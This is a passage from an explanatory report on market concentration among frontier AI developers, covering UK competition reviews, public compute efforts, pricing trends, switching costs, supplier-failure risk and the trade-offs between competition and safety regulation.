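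- **Microsoft and OpenAI:** in March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

These decisions were about whether each deal was a merger that the CMA could stop, so they do not show that the partnerships are harmless. In July 2025, a separate CMA inquiry concluded that competition in cloud computing was not working well and recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

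The companies have since loosened some of the ties themselves. Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025 and amended it in April 2026 to make it even less exclusive, according to a timeline in kube-dojo's *The Monopoly*. OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic rents computing power from at least five companies. Any one supplier has less control over a developer that uses several, but the developer still depends on a small group.

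### Can governments provide an alternative?

Governments can lower the cost of entry by providing computing power or paying for a model directly. Switzerland has done both. A public consortium trained Apertus on a public supercomputer and released the model, its data and its training code. The largest version took 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. A small country can therefore afford to train a useful model, but Apertus isn't close to the frontier. By the rule of thumb, OpenAI used about 160 times as much compute for GPT-6 Astra.

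Other state-backed models have had some success. Falcon, from a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, beat Meta's Llama on some benchmarks in 2023, as Vipra and Korinek noted. In 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to build national models. One of them was SK Telecom, whose A.X K2 probably took about as much compute to pre-train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.

Public computing power is still small compared with that of the leading developers. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer for researchers, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. OpenAI had roughly 320 times as much computing power at the end of that year. The European Commission has proposed up to five much larger centers, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even all five together might only match what one leading developer had in 2025, and the leading developers are adding capacity quickly.

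A government that wanted to compete at the frontier would have to pay for a new model every year, as companies do. It can more easily support models that companies neglect, such as those for languages with few speakers, or give university researchers enough chips to study how models work. Neither would do much to reduce concentration at the frontier.

### Will customers pay more?

With few competitors, firms can charge more, and customers have less choice if quality falls. So far, competition has lowered the price of a given level of ability. Mozilla finds that the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 costs roughly a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier, so the price has fallen by an average of about two-thirds a year.

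The price of the best models has not fallen so steadily. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for its successor, GPT-5. The far more capable GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8. Open-weight models don't always get cheaper either. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output token prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, though other companies can run its open-weight models and charge less.

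In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of running models close to its cost, because the leading models are similar and customers can easily switch between them. Developers would then struggle to recover their investment. At a profit margin of 5%, they and their suppliers would need $16–32 trillion in revenue a year to earn back $4–8 trillion in five years.

Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect developers to sell products that are harder to leave. A company can easily replace a model that answers isolated questions, but it would have much more trouble replacing an AI agent that has worked with every team and learned how the business runs. The low switching costs of 2026 are good evidence of competition now, but not of competition once companies rely on such agents. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* raises the same concern about business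 customers, but adds that AI tools might also make it easier to switch.

Vipra and Korinek suggest that governments may need to regulate leading developers somewhat like electricity companies, with rules on prices, quality and access. Goldstein and Salib would not regulate them for now, because the hope of temporary monopoly profits encourages companies to invest in better products, as it does with patents.

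Anthropic's accounts show why price controls would be risky. If a regulator had capped Anthropic's prices at 10% above the cost of serving customers, the same usage would have brought in about $2.6 billion in the first half of 2026, leaving only about $0.2 billion toward $9.7 billion of research costs. Rules that require equal access, or make it easier to move data to another supplier, would leave developers more money for research than a price cap would.

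### What happens if a supplier fails?

If much of the economy depends on one model, a single problem with it can affect many businesses at once. Vipra and Korinek write that companies adapting the model may inherit its errors, an attacker may tamper with its training data, or the developer may cut off a customer that has become a competitor. OpenAI, for example, moved to cut off Cursor after SpaceX bought it.

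A second supplier helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. Suppose two developers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, a customer that can use either one will have no service for about one hour in 10,000. If both depend on the same data center and always fail together, the customer is no better off than with one. Customers therefore need to know which cloud companies their suppliers use.

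A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if the developer withdraws it. But many companies adapt the same few models, so they may still share the same flaws.

### Are a few developers easier to oversee?

Governments can inspect three developers more thoroughly than 30. Vipra and Korinek add that firms facing less competition may feel less pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that a dominant firm would itself bear more of the cost of an accident.

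A few rich companies can greatly influence AI regulation. Vipra and Korinek report that large technology companies have lobbied the European Union to regulate businesses that use general-purpose models instead of the ones that make them. A government that depends on the same companies for essential services may also hesitate to punish them.

Safety rules can reduce the number of developers, because much of the cost of complying is the same for a small company as for a large one. In the first Cournot example, an extra $1 billion a year in fixed costs would cut the number of firms from five to four. Rules that apply only to the most expensive models would spare smaller developers most of this cost.

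Korinek and Vipra also see a conflict between competition and safety. Releasing a model's weights helps other companies compete, but the developer can't take the weights back if the model proves dangerous. Competing developers who agree to delay a risky model may break competition law. Korinek and Vipra suggest that competition authorities say clearly which safety agreements they will allow.
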